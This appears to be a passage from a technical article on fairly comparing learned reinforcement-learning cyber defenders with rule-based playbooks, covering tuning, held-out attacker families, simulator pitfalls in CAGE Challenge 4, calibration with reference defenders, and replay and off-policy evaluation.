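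Every number in a playbook rule is a setting that can be tuned. Suppose the playbook's author wants to try restoring after one, two or three alerts, forgetting old alerts after 5, 10 or 20 steps or never, and placing zero, one or three decoys on each server. Running each of the 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 versions for 100 episodes takes 3,600 episodes, a small fraction of what many learned defenders use in training. The author should get as many practice episodes as the learned defender, all against the training attackers, and should keep the version that does best against them.

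One person's playbook, like one training run, is a single sample. Having several people write playbooks independently shows how much the result depends on who wrote the playbook. The tester can report results for all the playbooks or select one by its score against the training attackers. If the tester instead selects the one that scores best against the held-out attacker, that attacker is no longer held out.

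Playbook writers should be free to use their general knowledge of how intrusions work, since that is much of what a playbook offers. But they should not know how the held-out attackers behave. Whoever designed those attackers therefore shouldn't write a playbook or choose the learned defender's training settings.

The tester then freezes the playbook, which CACAO's versioning rules make possible. A playbook's identifier and last-modified time together specify one exact version, any change requires a new modification time, and only the original creator may issue new versions under the same identifier. The tester should also freeze the detection rules. Otherwise, an update to a public collection such as Sigma could change the alerts between the first and second tests, and the playbook would seem to improve or worsen even though nobody had edited it.

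A few simple checks will expose a playbook that is still too weak. The playbook should clearly beat both random actions and doing nothing against the training attackers. It also helps to run a rule that reads the true state of the network, as Rice and colleagues did with one of their controls. Comparing that rule with an ordinary playbook gives a rough idea of how much performance is lost to poor information. The rule's score is not an upper limit, because a cleverer policy with the same information could do better.

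### FOE-Dreamer and its expert heuristic

Du and Kiekintveld's November 2026 experiment is one of the more realistic comparisons between learned and rule-based response. Their emulated network has eight machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three workstations. They run real services with known vulnerabilities, and scripted users browse, log in and transfer files. Every five seconds the defender receives information about each machine, such as alert counts and whether a trap has gone off. It can isolate or reboot a machine, increase logging, set up a decoy or wait. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the reward penalises both the attacker's progress and disruption to users.

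The two scripted attackers, Avoidant and Enticed, check machines for signs of deception. Avoidant leaves a machine as soon as any check finds something suspicious. Enticed tolerates suspicious signs when the target looks valuable.

FOE-Dreamer learns a model of how the network behaves and improves its policy mainly on episodes imagined with that model, so it needs less slow practice on the real machines. One component of the model covers the effects of the defender's own actions, and another covers the activity of ordinary users. A separate opponent model summarises the attacker's recent behaviour. In training, it learns to predict the attacker's next action and target using recordings of the attacker's actual actions. During the test, it uses only what the defender can observe.

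The expert heuristic follows a standard deception playbook. At the start, it puts a fake login service on one public server and a bait file on a randomly chosen internal server. It then isolates any machine where an intruder triggers a decoy or where an alert signals an attempt to gain higher privileges. If no further alerts arrive, it reboots the isolated machine once.

Each learned defender trained for three days on one graphics processor, with five training seeds. The scores below are averages, with the standard deviation across seeds. The percentages in brackets, calculated from these scores, are the share of the do-nothing loss that each defender prevented.

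| Defender | Against Avoidant | Against Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 ± 7 (73%) | −38 ± 5 (87%) |
| Rainbow (learned) | −102 ± 20 (43%) | −76 ± 17 (73%) |
| IQN (learned) | −118 ± 26 (34%) | −84 ± 21 (71%) |
| Expert heuristic | −138 ± 18 (22%) | −88 ± 15 (69%) |
| Random actions | −152 ± 28 (15%) | −242 ± 38 (15%) |
| Doing nothing | −178 ± 24 | −285 ± 32 |

FOE-Dreamer outscores the heuristic by a large margin against both attackers. But Rainbow and IQN, two standard algorithms that learn without building a model of the network, have average scores within 12 points of the heuristic's against Enticed. That difference is less than one standard deviation, so training alone did not give them a clear advantage over a few fixed rules.

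Against Avoidant, the heuristic finished only 14 points ahead of random actions, likely because it places both decoys before the attacker has done anything and then depends heavily on the attacker touching them. Avoidant looks for decoys and leaves when it suspects one, so it can carry on elsewhere without setting off the heuristic's main trigger. The learned defender can wait and choose where to place its decoys. A stronger playbook could do the same, and could also increase logging on machines with unexplained alerts.

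An episode takes about 500 seconds, so eight copies of the network running in parallel for three days can complete at most about 4,150 episodes. At 50 episodes per version, that would have been enough to test around 80 versions of the heuristic.

In an ablation, Du and Kiekintveld removed parts of the system and retrained it to see where its lead over the other learned defenders came from. Without the separate component for user activity, the scores fell to −62 against Avoidant and −48 against Enticed. Removing the opponent model as well lowered them to −78 and −58. This version still beat Rainbow by 24 and 18 points, so a good part of the gain came from learning with a model of the network. They did not test a version that kept the user component but dropped the opponent model, so the exact contribution of each part remains uncertain.

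The two components of the network model largely played their intended roles. A simple statistical model could explain 72% to 79% of the variation in user activity from the component meant to track it, but only 14% to 18% from the other. The second component was better at predicting the defender's own actions, getting 71% right compared with 21% for the user component.

These results do not measure robustness to a changed attacker, because Avoidant and Enticed both appeared in training and the opponent model learned to predict those two. The experiment estimates J(d, a) for these two attackers and has no held-out attacker for which to calculate level, change or regret. Du and Kiekintveld say they have not demonstrated transfer to unseen attackers.

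They do report a problem that an unfamiliar attacker could make worse. When the opponent model has not yet identified the attacker, the policy sometimes alternates between isolating machines and rebooting them, which disrupts users for no benefit. An attacker that resembles neither Avoidant nor Enticed might prolong that uncertainty or lead to a confident wrong guess. A first step towards finding out would be to train the defender and tune the heuristic on one of the two attackers, then test both on the other.

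### When the simulator penalises the playbook

A carefully written playbook can still lose because of the simulator that runs the test. Actions in Challenge 4 take several steps, and Rice and colleagues found that the simulator drops any order that reaches an agent before its previous action has finished. It returns no error and records the agent as having done nothing. If the dropped order was a Restore, the defender still receives the one-point penalty for using it.

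According to the official description, agents should wait while they are busy, but the observation it documents doesn't include whether an agent is busy. A playbook based on that observation would have to track how long each action takes. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem because their code reads the busy signal. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check, KEEP lost 99.58 more points per episode and H-MARL Expert lost 145.98 more. H-MARL Expert completed the same actions with and without the check, so its entire extra loss came from points deducted for orders that never ran.

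The effect on rules can be even larger. Rice and colleagues added a supervising rule to KEEP that reads the true state of the network and orders a Restore whenever an attacker is present on a machine. KEEP acts as usual for any agent with no compromised machines. One version of the rule sends orders even when the agent is busy, while the other waits until the agent is free.

| | KEEP alone | Rule sends orders at once | Rule waits |
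|---|---|---|---|
| Restore orders from the rule per episode | none | 401.8 | 74.3 |
| Restores on machines that really were compromised | 45.6% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Average score | −187.32 | −520.29 | −192.84 |

The impatient version trails KEEP by 333 points even though a larger share of its Restores hit a compromised machine. The two versions of the rule carried out identical actions in all 100 episodes, and the 327 points between them are penalties for orders that the simulator discarded. Comparing only the scores would therefore make the rule's decisions look much worse than they were. Without those penalties, the rule is 5.5 points behind KEEP, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 21.3 points behind to 10.1 ahead, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

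The rule has perfect information that no playbook would have, and KEEP itself ordered 35% of the Restores in the combined system, so the result doesn't compare KEEP with an ordinary playbook. It still matters because any playbook that sends orders without checking whether the agent is free would have the same fault.

Judging responses by how often they are correct can also be misleading. The combined system ran roughly 114 Restores per episode, about 74 of them on compromised machines. KEEP alone ran 77, about 35 of them on compromised machines. The combined system therefore made about twice as many correct Restores and a similar number of mistaken ones. This saved 31.4 points before Restore penalties, but the additional Restores added 36.9 points in penalties, so under this reward many of the extra correct Restores lost more points than they saved.

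The percentage also depends on what counts as correct. An attacker was present just before the Restore finished in 45.6% of KEEP's Restores. If a Restore counts as correct whenever there has been an alert for the machine since it was last cleaned, KEEP's figure rises to 71.6%. A tester who used one definition for the playbook and the other for the learned defender could reverse their ranking.

Dropped orders can also distort a comparison between two playbooks. Rice and colleagues found that a rule defender with decoys scored 243.6 points worse than a similar one without them when both faced an attacker focused on disruption and had a supervising rule in place. This gap overstated any harm from the decoys themselves. Only 203.7 of the 772.5 decoys the defender proposed per episode went ahead, and its busier agents also missed more of the supervisor's orders. Once all orders waited for a free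 agent, the gap shrank to 40.7 points.

The tester should run the playbook and the learned defender through the same interface and give both access to the busy signal. The tester should also log every order sent, action completed and penalty applied, and check the logs from runs against the training attackers before freezing the playbook. If many orders never run, the playbook's author can still add a rule to wait for a free agent.

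## Choosing attackers the defender has not seen

After freezing the playbook and the learned policy, the tester needs attackers that were not used to build either. Few published comparisons include any. Rice and colleagues found three tables that rank defenders for CAGE Challenge 4, and all three use only FiniteStateRedAgent, the scripted attacker that comes with the simulator. Failure to generalise to new attackers has been a known problem since at least 2024, when *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, which introduced H-MARL, listed it among the faults of earlier defenders.

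### Six kinds of change

The table shows how six kinds of change affect π, the attacker's strategy. It lists them roughly in order of distance from training, closest first.

| Change | What happens to π | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Nothing; only chance events differ | The same script meets different false alarms and failed exploits |
| Speed or stealth | Probability moves between faster and quieter ways of doing the same thing | The attacker always uses the slow scan |
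| Order of targets | The same actions reach machines in a different order | The attacker goes through one zone before touching another |
| Goal | Different machines or final actions become worthwhile | The attacker steals data instead of disrupting a service |
| New actions | π covers actions that did not exist in training | The attacker gains an exploit that monitoring rarely catches |
| Response to the defender | π depends on what has happened to the attacker so far | The attacker gives up on a method that keeps failing |

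A small change in π can greatly change what the defender observes. In Challenge 4, for example, a fast scan takes one step and has a 75% chance of raising an alert, while a slow scan takes three steps and has a 25% chance. The stock attacker uses each equally often, so 12 scans take it 24 steps and raise six alerts on average. An attacker that always scans fast takes 12 steps and raises nine alerts on average, and one that always scans slowly takes 36 steps and raises three. The alert rate during scanning therefore ranges from one to nine every 12 steps, although all three attackers are looking for the same thing.

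*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes scripted attackers for Cyberwheel that isolate two of the other changes. Two scripts try to disrupt every server, but one picks the next server at random and the other takes servers in the order it discovered them, so comparing them tests only the order of targets. Another script searches for a single designated machine, which changes the goal.

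Giving the attacker new actions is a bigger step because the defender has no experience of their effects. KEEP collapsed against an attacker with two such actions, flooding and a stealthy exploit. The attackers in the last row of the table range from scripts that avoid repeating failures to attackers trained against one particular defender.

The network has to stay the same while the attacker changes, or the tester can't separate their effects. Wolk and colleagues added routes to the Challenge 2 network so that each of four user machines led to the same two enterprise servers instead of to only one. BLine's script didn't change, but it could now take paths the defenders had not seen. The score of one of their learned defenders, Ensemble, fell from −12.08 to −20.8 against BLine over 100 steps. Its score against Meander barely changed, because Meander takes over every user machine before going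 further.

### Which changes to test first

No test can cover every possible attacker, so evidence about real attacks should influence which ones to include. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports its findings in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Compared with people working without them, the tools are faster, search more exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, although the NCSC warns that future tools may put more emphasis on stealth.

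These findings favour testing speed and persistence first. A tester can test both with actions the simulator already has, by making the attacker move faster, return to machines it has lost and keep working on those it holds.

An experiment by Rice and colleagues shows how much damage such changes can do. They wrote an attacker called Wrecker by hand, without searching for a defender's weaknesses. It uses the same actions as the stock attacker but with different probabilities. In a subnet it has not yet explored, it exploits a scanned machine with probability 0.80 instead of 0.50, and escalates from user to root access with probability 0.90 instead of 0.50. Once it has root access, it spends more of its time on disruption. It also strongly prefers to return to machines where it already has root access.

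Wrecker uses no new techniques, but both defenders lost about six times as many points to it as to the stock attacker. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 against the stock attacker to −1115.65 against Wrecker, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.43 to −842.76.

Rice and colleagues also isolated the effect of Wrecker's new action probabilities by combining them with the stock attacker's random choice of machine. KEEP scored −316.62 against this version, so the new probabilities alone lowered its score by 129 points. Its score fell by the other 799 points only when the attacker also kept returning to machines it controlled.

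The NCSC's findings are weaker grounds for ignoring new actions. A technique the NCSC knows can still be new to a learned defender whose simulator never included it, as flooding and stealthy exploits were to KEEP. The supply of exploitable flaws is also growing. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC notes that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* added that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

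Incident reports also over-represent attackers that somebody noticed. If quiet attacks are going undetected, the NCSC would see mostly noisy ones. A reasonable order is to test speed and persistence first, then known techniques missing from the simulator, and then stealth. Attackers' goals depend more on the organisation than on which attack tools are popular, because a hospital and a design firm have different things to lose.

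### Splitting by family instead of by episode

Randomly splitting attack episodes into training and test sets, as is common in machine learning, puts the same attacker in both. The test episodes have new false alarms and new failed exploits, but the attacker's policy π is the same, so a defender can score well by learning that attacker's habits. Training on some environment seeds and testing on others has the same flaw.

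The leak is easy to miss because one script can produce very different episodes. Masukawa and colleagues plotted 50 runs of a single scripted attacker against a fixed defender, and the sequences of actions branched so widely that an observer could take them for the work of several attackers.

To collect attack trajectories for Challenge 4, they repeatedly drew a scripted attacker and a seed at random, which produced 9,500 trajectories for training and 500 for validation. They describe 12 scripts, so an even draw would put about 790 trajectories from each into the training set. This random split suits their purpose, which is to train new attackers and test them on unfamiliar network states. But a defender trained and tested on the same split would face hardly any unfamiliar strategies in testing.

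The alternative is to hold out a whole attacker family, meaning attackers that share a strategy, goal or set of actions and differ only in details. Names are a poor guide to families. Six of the 12 scripts concentrate on particular zones, using almost identical logic: TargetA, TargetB, and versions of each restricted to one of its two zones. Training on TargetA and holding out "TargetA restricted" would leak nearly everything. A sensible grouping has five families:

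- the stock attacker
- the six that concentrate on a zone
- Combined and FailureTracker, which avoid whatever has failed before
- Impacter and Degrader, which put more effort into disruption
- an attacker that acts at random

Even these five families may be too similar to treat as separate. All but the random attacker track their progress on each machine the way the stock attacker does, so a defender that had learned to exploit that method would do well against four of the five. At least one held-out attacker should be built from different code, preferably by a different author.

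With only a few families, the result depends heavily on which one the tester holds out. Rotation reduces that dependence. For each family in turn, the tester trains the learned defender and tunes the playbook on all the others, freezes both, and runs them against the family left out. With k families, the average level is

average level = (1/k) × Σᵢ J(d₋ᵢ, Fᵢ)

where d₋ᵢ is the defender built without family i, and J(d₋ᵢ, Fᵢ) is its mean score against that family. The individual results matter too, because an average can hide one disastrous family. Foley and colleagues' cross-test of BLine and Meander was a rotation with k = 2.

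Rotation takes a lot of compute for the learned defender. Five families and five training seeds require 25 training runs, and the tester also has to repeat any search for training settings in every round.

A playbook author who has studied TargetA in round one can't forget it when TargetA is held out in round two. The tester can recruit a different author for each round. It takes less work to have one author write the structure of the rules before seeing any of the attacker families, then let an automatic search choose new thresholds each round.

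Rotation evaluates a method of building defenders, since every round produces a different defender. To test the exact policy it plans to deploy, an organisation needs one more attacker family that it does not use until that policy is final.

### RandomMeander, a small change with three readings

In 2022, Wolk and colleagues ran six learned defenders from Challenge 2, along with Heuristic Restore and two other simple baselines, against an attacker that none of the learned defenders had trained on. Later tests of this kind followed the same design.

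The new attacker, RandomMeander, differs from Meander in one rule. Meander keeps a list of machines it has exploited and won't exploit one again unless its latest attempt there failed. This keeps it from attacking machines it already holds, but it also never retakes a machine the defender has cleaned. RandomMeander keeps no list and picks any known machine at random, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls but sometimes retakes ones it has lost.

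All six defenders use PPO. Ensemble combines seven policies that vote on each action, and Multi-Ensemble combines five such ensembles. Tuned PPO is a single policy whose training settings came from an automated search. HPPO uses one policy to choose the action and another to choose the machine. Transfer Learning is a single policy trained on a series of attackers and episode lengths. TL + Embedding was trained on a similar schedule with randomly varied attackers, and also learned an embedding (a numerical representation).

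The scores below are averages over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. The last two columns, calculated from those scores, give the share of the do-nothing loss that each defender prevented.

| Defender | Meander | RandomMeander | Change | Share, Meander | Share, RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer Learning | −18.24 | −24.68 | −6.44 | 98.1% | 96.9% |
| Multi-Ensemble | −19.45 | −26.83 | −7.38 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
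| Ensemble | −19.81 | −26.34 | −6.53 | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| Tuned PPO | −22.82 | −37.54 | −14.72 | 97.7% | 95.3% |
| TL + Embedding | −24.31 | −26.95 | −2.64 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| HPPO | −57.89 | −42.08 | +15.81 | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| Heuristic Restore | −192.62 | −175.22 | +17.40 | 80.2% | 77.9% |
| Random actions | −566.41 | −428.16 | +138.25 | 41.8% | 46.1% |
| Doing nothing | −972.43 | −794.00 | +178.43 | | |

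Judged by change, the rule looks sturdier than most of the learned defenders. Heuristic Restore improved by 17.4 points, while five of the six learned defenders got worse. In percentages, Ensemble's loss grew by 33% and Tuned PPO's by 64.5%, while the rule's shrank by 9.0%. (Wolk and colleagues print an improvement of 10.6% for the rule, which doesn't match their scores.)

The learned defenders had much better absolute scores. Against RandomMeander, Heuristic Restore lost 6.7 times as many points as Ensemble and more than four times as many as HPPO, the weakest of the six learned defenders. The improvement in Heuristic Restore's score would not give an organisation a reason to choose it over them.

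The share of the do-nothing loss that each defender prevents accounts for RandomMeander being a weaker attacker overall. On this measure, Ensemble fell by 1.3 percentage points and Heuristic Restore by 2.3, so the rule's apparent improvement disappears.

Even this measure can be interpreted in different ways. Ensemble let through 2.0% of the potential loss before the change and 3.3% after it, an increase of 63%. For the rule, the proportion rose from 19.8% to 22.1%, an increase of 11%. Ensemble still prevents far more harm than the rule, which is what matters to someone concerned with total harm. The 63% increase is more useful for judging how much Ensemble relied on Meander's habits.

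Wolk and colleagues attribute part of the learned defenders' decline to RandomMeander retaking machines it has lost, which the defenders had not seen in training. But this behaviour may also be harder to defend against, even for a defender trained against it. The do-nothing baseline can't be used to test this, because it never removes the attacker from a machine and so leaves RandomMeander nothing to retake. It still benefits from the turns RandomMeander wastes.

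Heuristic Restore is a fixed rule, so training could not have made Meander more familiar to it than RandomMeander. Against RandomMeander, it still lost 11% more than it would have if its loss had shrunk in proportion to the do-nothing loss. If that 11% reflects real difficulty for any defender that evicts intruders, most of Ensemble's 63% still seems to come from unfamiliarity. This is a rough inference from one rule. Testing a defender trained against RandomMeander would give a better estimate, but Wolk and colleagues did not train one.

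HPPO's improvement could also have more than one explanation. Wolk and colleagues suggest that its two-part design may be less specialised to each attacker. But HPPO also had the most room to improve, since it lost more than twice as much to Meander as any other learned defender. It was still the weakest of the six against RandomMeander.

RandomMeander is a mild change from Meander, which all six defenders had faced in training. It belongs to the same family and uses the same actions for the same goal. This small change produced a measurable decline in performance, but the result gives little indication of how the defenders would do against a different family of attackers.

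### When the unfamiliar attacker is easier

A defender can pass a test against unseen attackers because those attackers are weak. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP, without retraining it, against eight of the attacker scripts from Masukawa and colleagues, for 100 episodes each. KEEP did better against seven of them than against the stock attacker.

| Attacker | Main difference from the stock attacker | KEEP's score |
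|---|---|---|
| TargetA restricted | Concentrates on the restricted zone of network A | −98.52 |
| TargetA operational | Concentrates on the operational zone of network A | −99.89 |
| TargetA | Concentrates on both zones of network A | −104.18 |
| TargetB | Concentrates on both zones of network B | −116.25 |
| TargetB restricted | Concentrates on the restricted zone of network B | −117.93 |
| TargetB operational | Concentrates on the operational zone of network B | −127.31 |
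| Combined | Avoids machines and actions with a record of failure | −165.87 |
| Stock | | −187.32 |
| FailureTracker | Avoids machines where its actions have often failed | −205.66 |

Seven out of eight is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because the eight attackers come from only two families. The six that concentrate on a zone account for all the large improvements. When picking a target, they give most machines in their chosen zone 100 times the usual weight, and they give four times the weight to exploiting a machine there. On other machines, they halve the weight on escalating to root access. Their attacks probably leave much of the network alone, and in Challenge 4 the defenders lose points mainly when users somewhere on the network can't work.

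Combined and FailureTracker adapt in simple ways during the episode. Both become less likely to choose a machine as failures there accumulate. FailureTracker also stops trying to exploit a scanned machine after three failures. Combined tracks the success rate of each type of action on each machine and, if the rate falls below 30%, cuts that action's weight on that machine to a tenth.

KEEP scored about 20 points higher against one of these two attackers than against the stock attacker, and about 20 points lower against the other. Runs of the unchanged KEEP against the stock attacker differed by as much as 14.9 points, so neither result is strong evidence of how KEEP handles a changed attacker. The results are also weak evidence of how it would handle the AI tools the NCSC describes, because these scripts respond to failure mostly by trying something else they already had, while a more capable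 attacker might work out why an exploit failed and fix it.

Masukawa and colleagues' two disruption-focused scripts would have made a more demanding test. Impacter gives machines in the operational zones 100 times the usual weight and quadruples its preference for Impact there. Degrader favours machines where it has root access and quadruples its preference for degrading their services. Rice and colleagues report no scores for either, but Wrecker, which has a similar emphasis, did enormous damage. A tester would have concluded that KEEP copes well with unfamiliar attackers from the eight scripts alone, and the opposite from Wrecker alone.

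### Calibrating difficulty with reference defenders

A tester can't tell from KEEP's scores alone whether an attacker is weak or KEEP handles it well. To find out, the tester can run the same set of reference defenders against every attacker. The simplest reference defender does nothing, so its results measure how much harm the attacker causes unopposed.

A defender that does nothing against the stock attacker in Challenge 4 scores −6592.68, and KEEP prevents 97.2% of that loss. Rice and colleagues report no do-nothing scores for the eight other scripts, so the same percentage can't be calculated for them. KEEP's best score, −98.52 against TargetA restricted, is almost 90 points better than its score against the stock attacker. If doing nothing against TargetA restricted lost about 3,470 points, KEEP would again have prevented 97.2% of the loss. If it lost only 2,000, KEEP would have prevented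 95.1%. Running a hundred do-nothing episodes against TargetA restricted would show whether KEEP did relatively better or worse there than against the stock attacker, and would require no training.

RandomMeander shows why a defender that does nothing isn't enough as a reference. The reference set also needs an eviction rule, because some attackers are harder only for defenders that evict intruders. A rule that relies on decoys would reveal which attackers are good at avoiding decoys. These rules should be simple and stay the same for every attacker.

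The tester also needs an estimate of what a good defender could achieve, and can get one by training a defender with information that no real one would have. Wolk and colleagues trained one called Full Visibility, which received no false alarms, missed no attacks and was told which attacker it faced. Over 100 steps against Meander, it scored −15.18 and Ensemble scored −19.81. Against BLine, however, Ensemble did better, scoring −12.08 to Full Visibility's −14.94, so Full Visibility's score isn't an upper limit. Wolk and colleagues report no result for Full Visibility against RandomMeander.

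Given a strong reference, the tester can place any defender on a common scale for each attacker:

position = [J(d, a) − J(nothing, a)] / [J(reference, a) − J(nothing, a)]

A defender no better than doing nothing scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. If the reference is replaced with a perfect result of zero loss, the formula gives the share of the loss from doing nothing that the defender prevents. Both measures become unreliable for attackers that do almost no harm.

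The choice of strong reference can change the conclusion. Rice and colleagues gave one rule access to the true state of the network. It restores any compromised machine, but no machine more than once every 30 steps. Against Wrecker it scored −274.88, about 841 points better than KEEP, which suggests that Wrecker can be countered much more effectively and that KEEP responds to it poorly.

Continuing KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs produced average gains of only 26, 72 and 109 points. By that standard, KEEP lost little because Wrecker was unfamiliar, and Wrecker is hard for a defender like KEEP. Both readings are possible, since the rule's perfect information exaggerates what a real defender could do, while longer or better training might have gained more. Reporting both comparisons gives a range for the avoidable loss, which is very wide here.

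Rice and colleagues created variants of Wrecker by keeping its action probabilities and changing only how much weight it puts on machines where it already has root access. This method can provide attackers that fall between easy and devastating.

| Weight on machines with root access | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| 4% | −325.11 |
| 16% | −539.17 |
| 32% | −773.08 |
| 48% | −928.16 |
| 64% (full Wrecker) | −1115.65 |

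A series like this shows whether a defender degrades gradually or suddenly, and whether a playbook overtakes it. KEEP declined steadily, but Rice and colleagues did not run an ordinary playbook without supervision against the same series, so it is unknown whether or where one would overtake KEEP.

The tester should calibrate and choose the attackers before running either of the defenders being compared. The list should draw on several families and include some attackers that are easier for the reference defenders than those in training and some that are harder. If the tester dropped attackers because the learned defender handles them well, or added more of the kind that hurts it, the list would target that defender's weaknesses, and the playbook would win partly because nobody had searched for its own.

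## What recorded attacks, emulated networks and shadow running can show

A tester can run a scripted attacker such as Wrecker in a simulator as often as necessary, but a real intrusion usually leaves only logs. Replaying those logs can test a new defender against an attacker it has never seen, but only until it acts differently from the original defender. After that point, the recording no longer shows what would have happened, because the recorded attacker was reacting to the original defender.

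### Where a recording stops applying

In this invented intrusion, an attacker controls a workstation and wants to disrupt a file server. The tester replays the log to a new defender, which isolates the workstation at step 3.

| Step | Recorded attacker | Recorded defender | Tested defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the machines on the network | Waits | Waits |
| 2 | Scans the server, raising an alert | Waits | Waits |
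| 3 | Scans the server again | Analyses the server | Isolates the workstation |
| 4 | Exploits the server from the workstation | Waits | Recording no longer applies |
| 5–6 | Gains root access and copies files | Analyses, then restores the server | |
| 7–10 | Exploits the server again and shuts it down | Waits | |

Both defenders wait through steps 1 and 2, so the tested defender sees the same alerts it would have seen in the real incident. Isolating the workstation then makes the exploit at step 4 impossible, but the log still contains the alert the exploit caused. If the tester keeps playing the log, the defender has to respond to an attack that could not have happened, and the tester may blame it for a shutdown it had already prevented.

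Assuming that the defender won at step 3 would be just as wrong. The attacker might have given up, but it might also have switched to another machine or waited for someone to reconnect the workstation. Even in the recording, the attacker exploits the server again at step 7 only because the recorded defender had restored it.

Dhir, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Active Cyber Defence*, give this counterfactual problem as one reason to simulate attacks instead of learning defences from real data. They distinguish between observing a variable's value and setting it. For example, logs might show that servers are lost more often after analysts isolate a workstation, even if isolation doesn't cause the losses, because analysts isolate workstations during the worst attacks.

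### What replay does test

A recording is good evidence for comparing two defenders until one takes an action on the network that the other doesn't. Replay can therefore measure whether a defender reacts to an attack, how quickly it reacts and what it does first. In the example, the tested defender acts one step after the first alert. A playbook that waits for two alerts would act a step later on the same recording. Because both receive identical alerts, even a few recordings can show a consistent difference in speed.

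A recording is a better test of defensive actions that the attacker can't notice, such as extra logging, than of those the attacker can. But it still lacks any information that nobody collected at the time. For example, it contains the result of analysing a machine only if someone analysed that machine during the recorded attack.

Testers can measure false alarms by replaying recordings of quiet periods. This is harder with real logs because they rarely include a reliable record of whether and when an attack took place, as Dhir and colleagues point out. An apparent false alarm could be a correct response to an undetected intrusion. Recordings of staged attacks avoid this problem because the tester knows when each attack began.

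Replay is better at exposing failure than at proving success. Suppose a held-out attacker was recorded with no defender intervening. If the tested defender also does nothing throughout the replay, the recorded damage is the damage it would have allowed. If it does intervene, the recording shows that it reacted but not whether its reaction would have limited the damage.

### Estimating a score from another defender's logs

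Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate a defender's full score from episodes in which a different defender was in control. It gives more weight to episodes where the old defender happened to act as the new one would. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard method, importance sampling, which works as follows:

1. For each step t of a logged episode, find the response uₜ and the probability b(uₜ | hₜ) with which the old defender chose it, given the history hₜ of what it had observed and done.
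2. Calculate d(uₜ | hₜ), the probability that the tested defender would have chosen the same response after the same history.
3. Divide the tested defender's probability by the old defender's to get the ratio ρₜ for that step.
4. Multiply the ratios for all the steps to get the episode's weight.
5. Multiply each episode's score by its weight and average the results.

For n episodes with scores Rᵢ, the estimate is

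estimated J(d, a) = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢ × Rᵢ, where w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

The probability of an episode is the probability of the defender's choices multiplied by the probability of everything else, including the attacker's moves, the alerts and luck. Given the same history, everything else is equally likely under both defenders, so it cancels out when the tester divides the episode's probability under one defender by its probability under the other. The tester therefore doesn't need to know the attacker's strategy. But the attacker must be the same for both defenders, so the tester can't use logs of an old attacker to score a defender against a new one.

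The method needs the old defender's action probabilities, and the log must contain everything that defender used to make its choices. The old defender must also have had some chance of choosing every response the tested defender might choose, a condition called coverage. If the old defender never isolated a machine, its log contains no evidence about what happens after isolation.

Even with good coverage, the weights can become unmanageably large. Suppose the old defender chose an action with probability 0.1 and the tested defender would choose it with probability 0.3. The ratio is 3, and ten such steps give a weight of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. One such episode among 10,000, with a score of −100, would lower the estimated average by about 590 points.

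Such an episode would be extremely rare, but more ordinary episodes cause problems too. Suppose each step offers two choices, which the old defender makes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and the tested defender with 0.3 and 0.7. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 logged episodes of ten steps would then be about as informative as 250 episodes run with the tested defender. If each episode had 30 steps, the shortest length in CAGE Challenge 2, the 10,000 logged episodes would be less informative than a single episode run with the tested defender.

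This problem is general. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some assumptions, the variance must grow at least exponentially with the length of an episode. One common refinement weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance. Another divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes. This limits extreme estimates but adds some bias, and in the example above a single episode would still carry about 86% of the total weight.

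### Adding a model of the outcome

A doubly robust estimate combines importance sampling with a model that predicts the rest of an episode's score. Working backwards from the last step, Jiang and Li calculate

Vₜ = V̂(hₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(hₜ, uₜ)]

Vₜ is the estimated score from step t onwards, and rₜ is the reward at step t. Q̂ is the model's prediction after a particular response, and V̂ is the average of those predictions over the responses the tested defender might choose. The importance ratio now multiplies only the model's error instead of the whole score.

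Suppose the model predicts −30 after Restore and −20 after waiting, and the tested defender would restore with probability 0.3. V̂ is then −23. Suppose also that the old defender chose Restore in the log, with a ratio of 3, and the rest of the episode scored −34. Plain importance sampling gives 3 × −34 = −102, while the doubly robust estimate is −23 + 3 × (−34 + 30) = −35.

If the action probabilities are known and coverage is adequate, the estimate is unbiased even when the outcome model is poor. Neither the outcome model nor the tested defender may be trained on the episodes being scored. If the probabilities are unknown, as they would be for human analysts, the tester has to estimate them. With enough data, the result is then accurate if either the estimated probabilities or the outcome model is right, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

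Jiang and Li show that the method mainly reduces the noise from the defender's choices. Even with a perfect model, the variance can stay large if the environment itself is random, and intrusions involve many failed exploits and false alarms. A model fitted to old attacks may also predict an unfamiliar attacker's behaviour badly. The method therefore seems better suited to checking a small change to a defender than to testing the defender against a very different attacker.

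### Why a playbook often can't be scored this way

A deterministic playbook gives one response a probability of 1 and all others 0, so a single mismatch with the log makes the weight of the whole episode zero. If a learned defender chose the playbook's response half the time at each step, only one episode in 1,024 would match for ten steps, and about one in a billion for 30.

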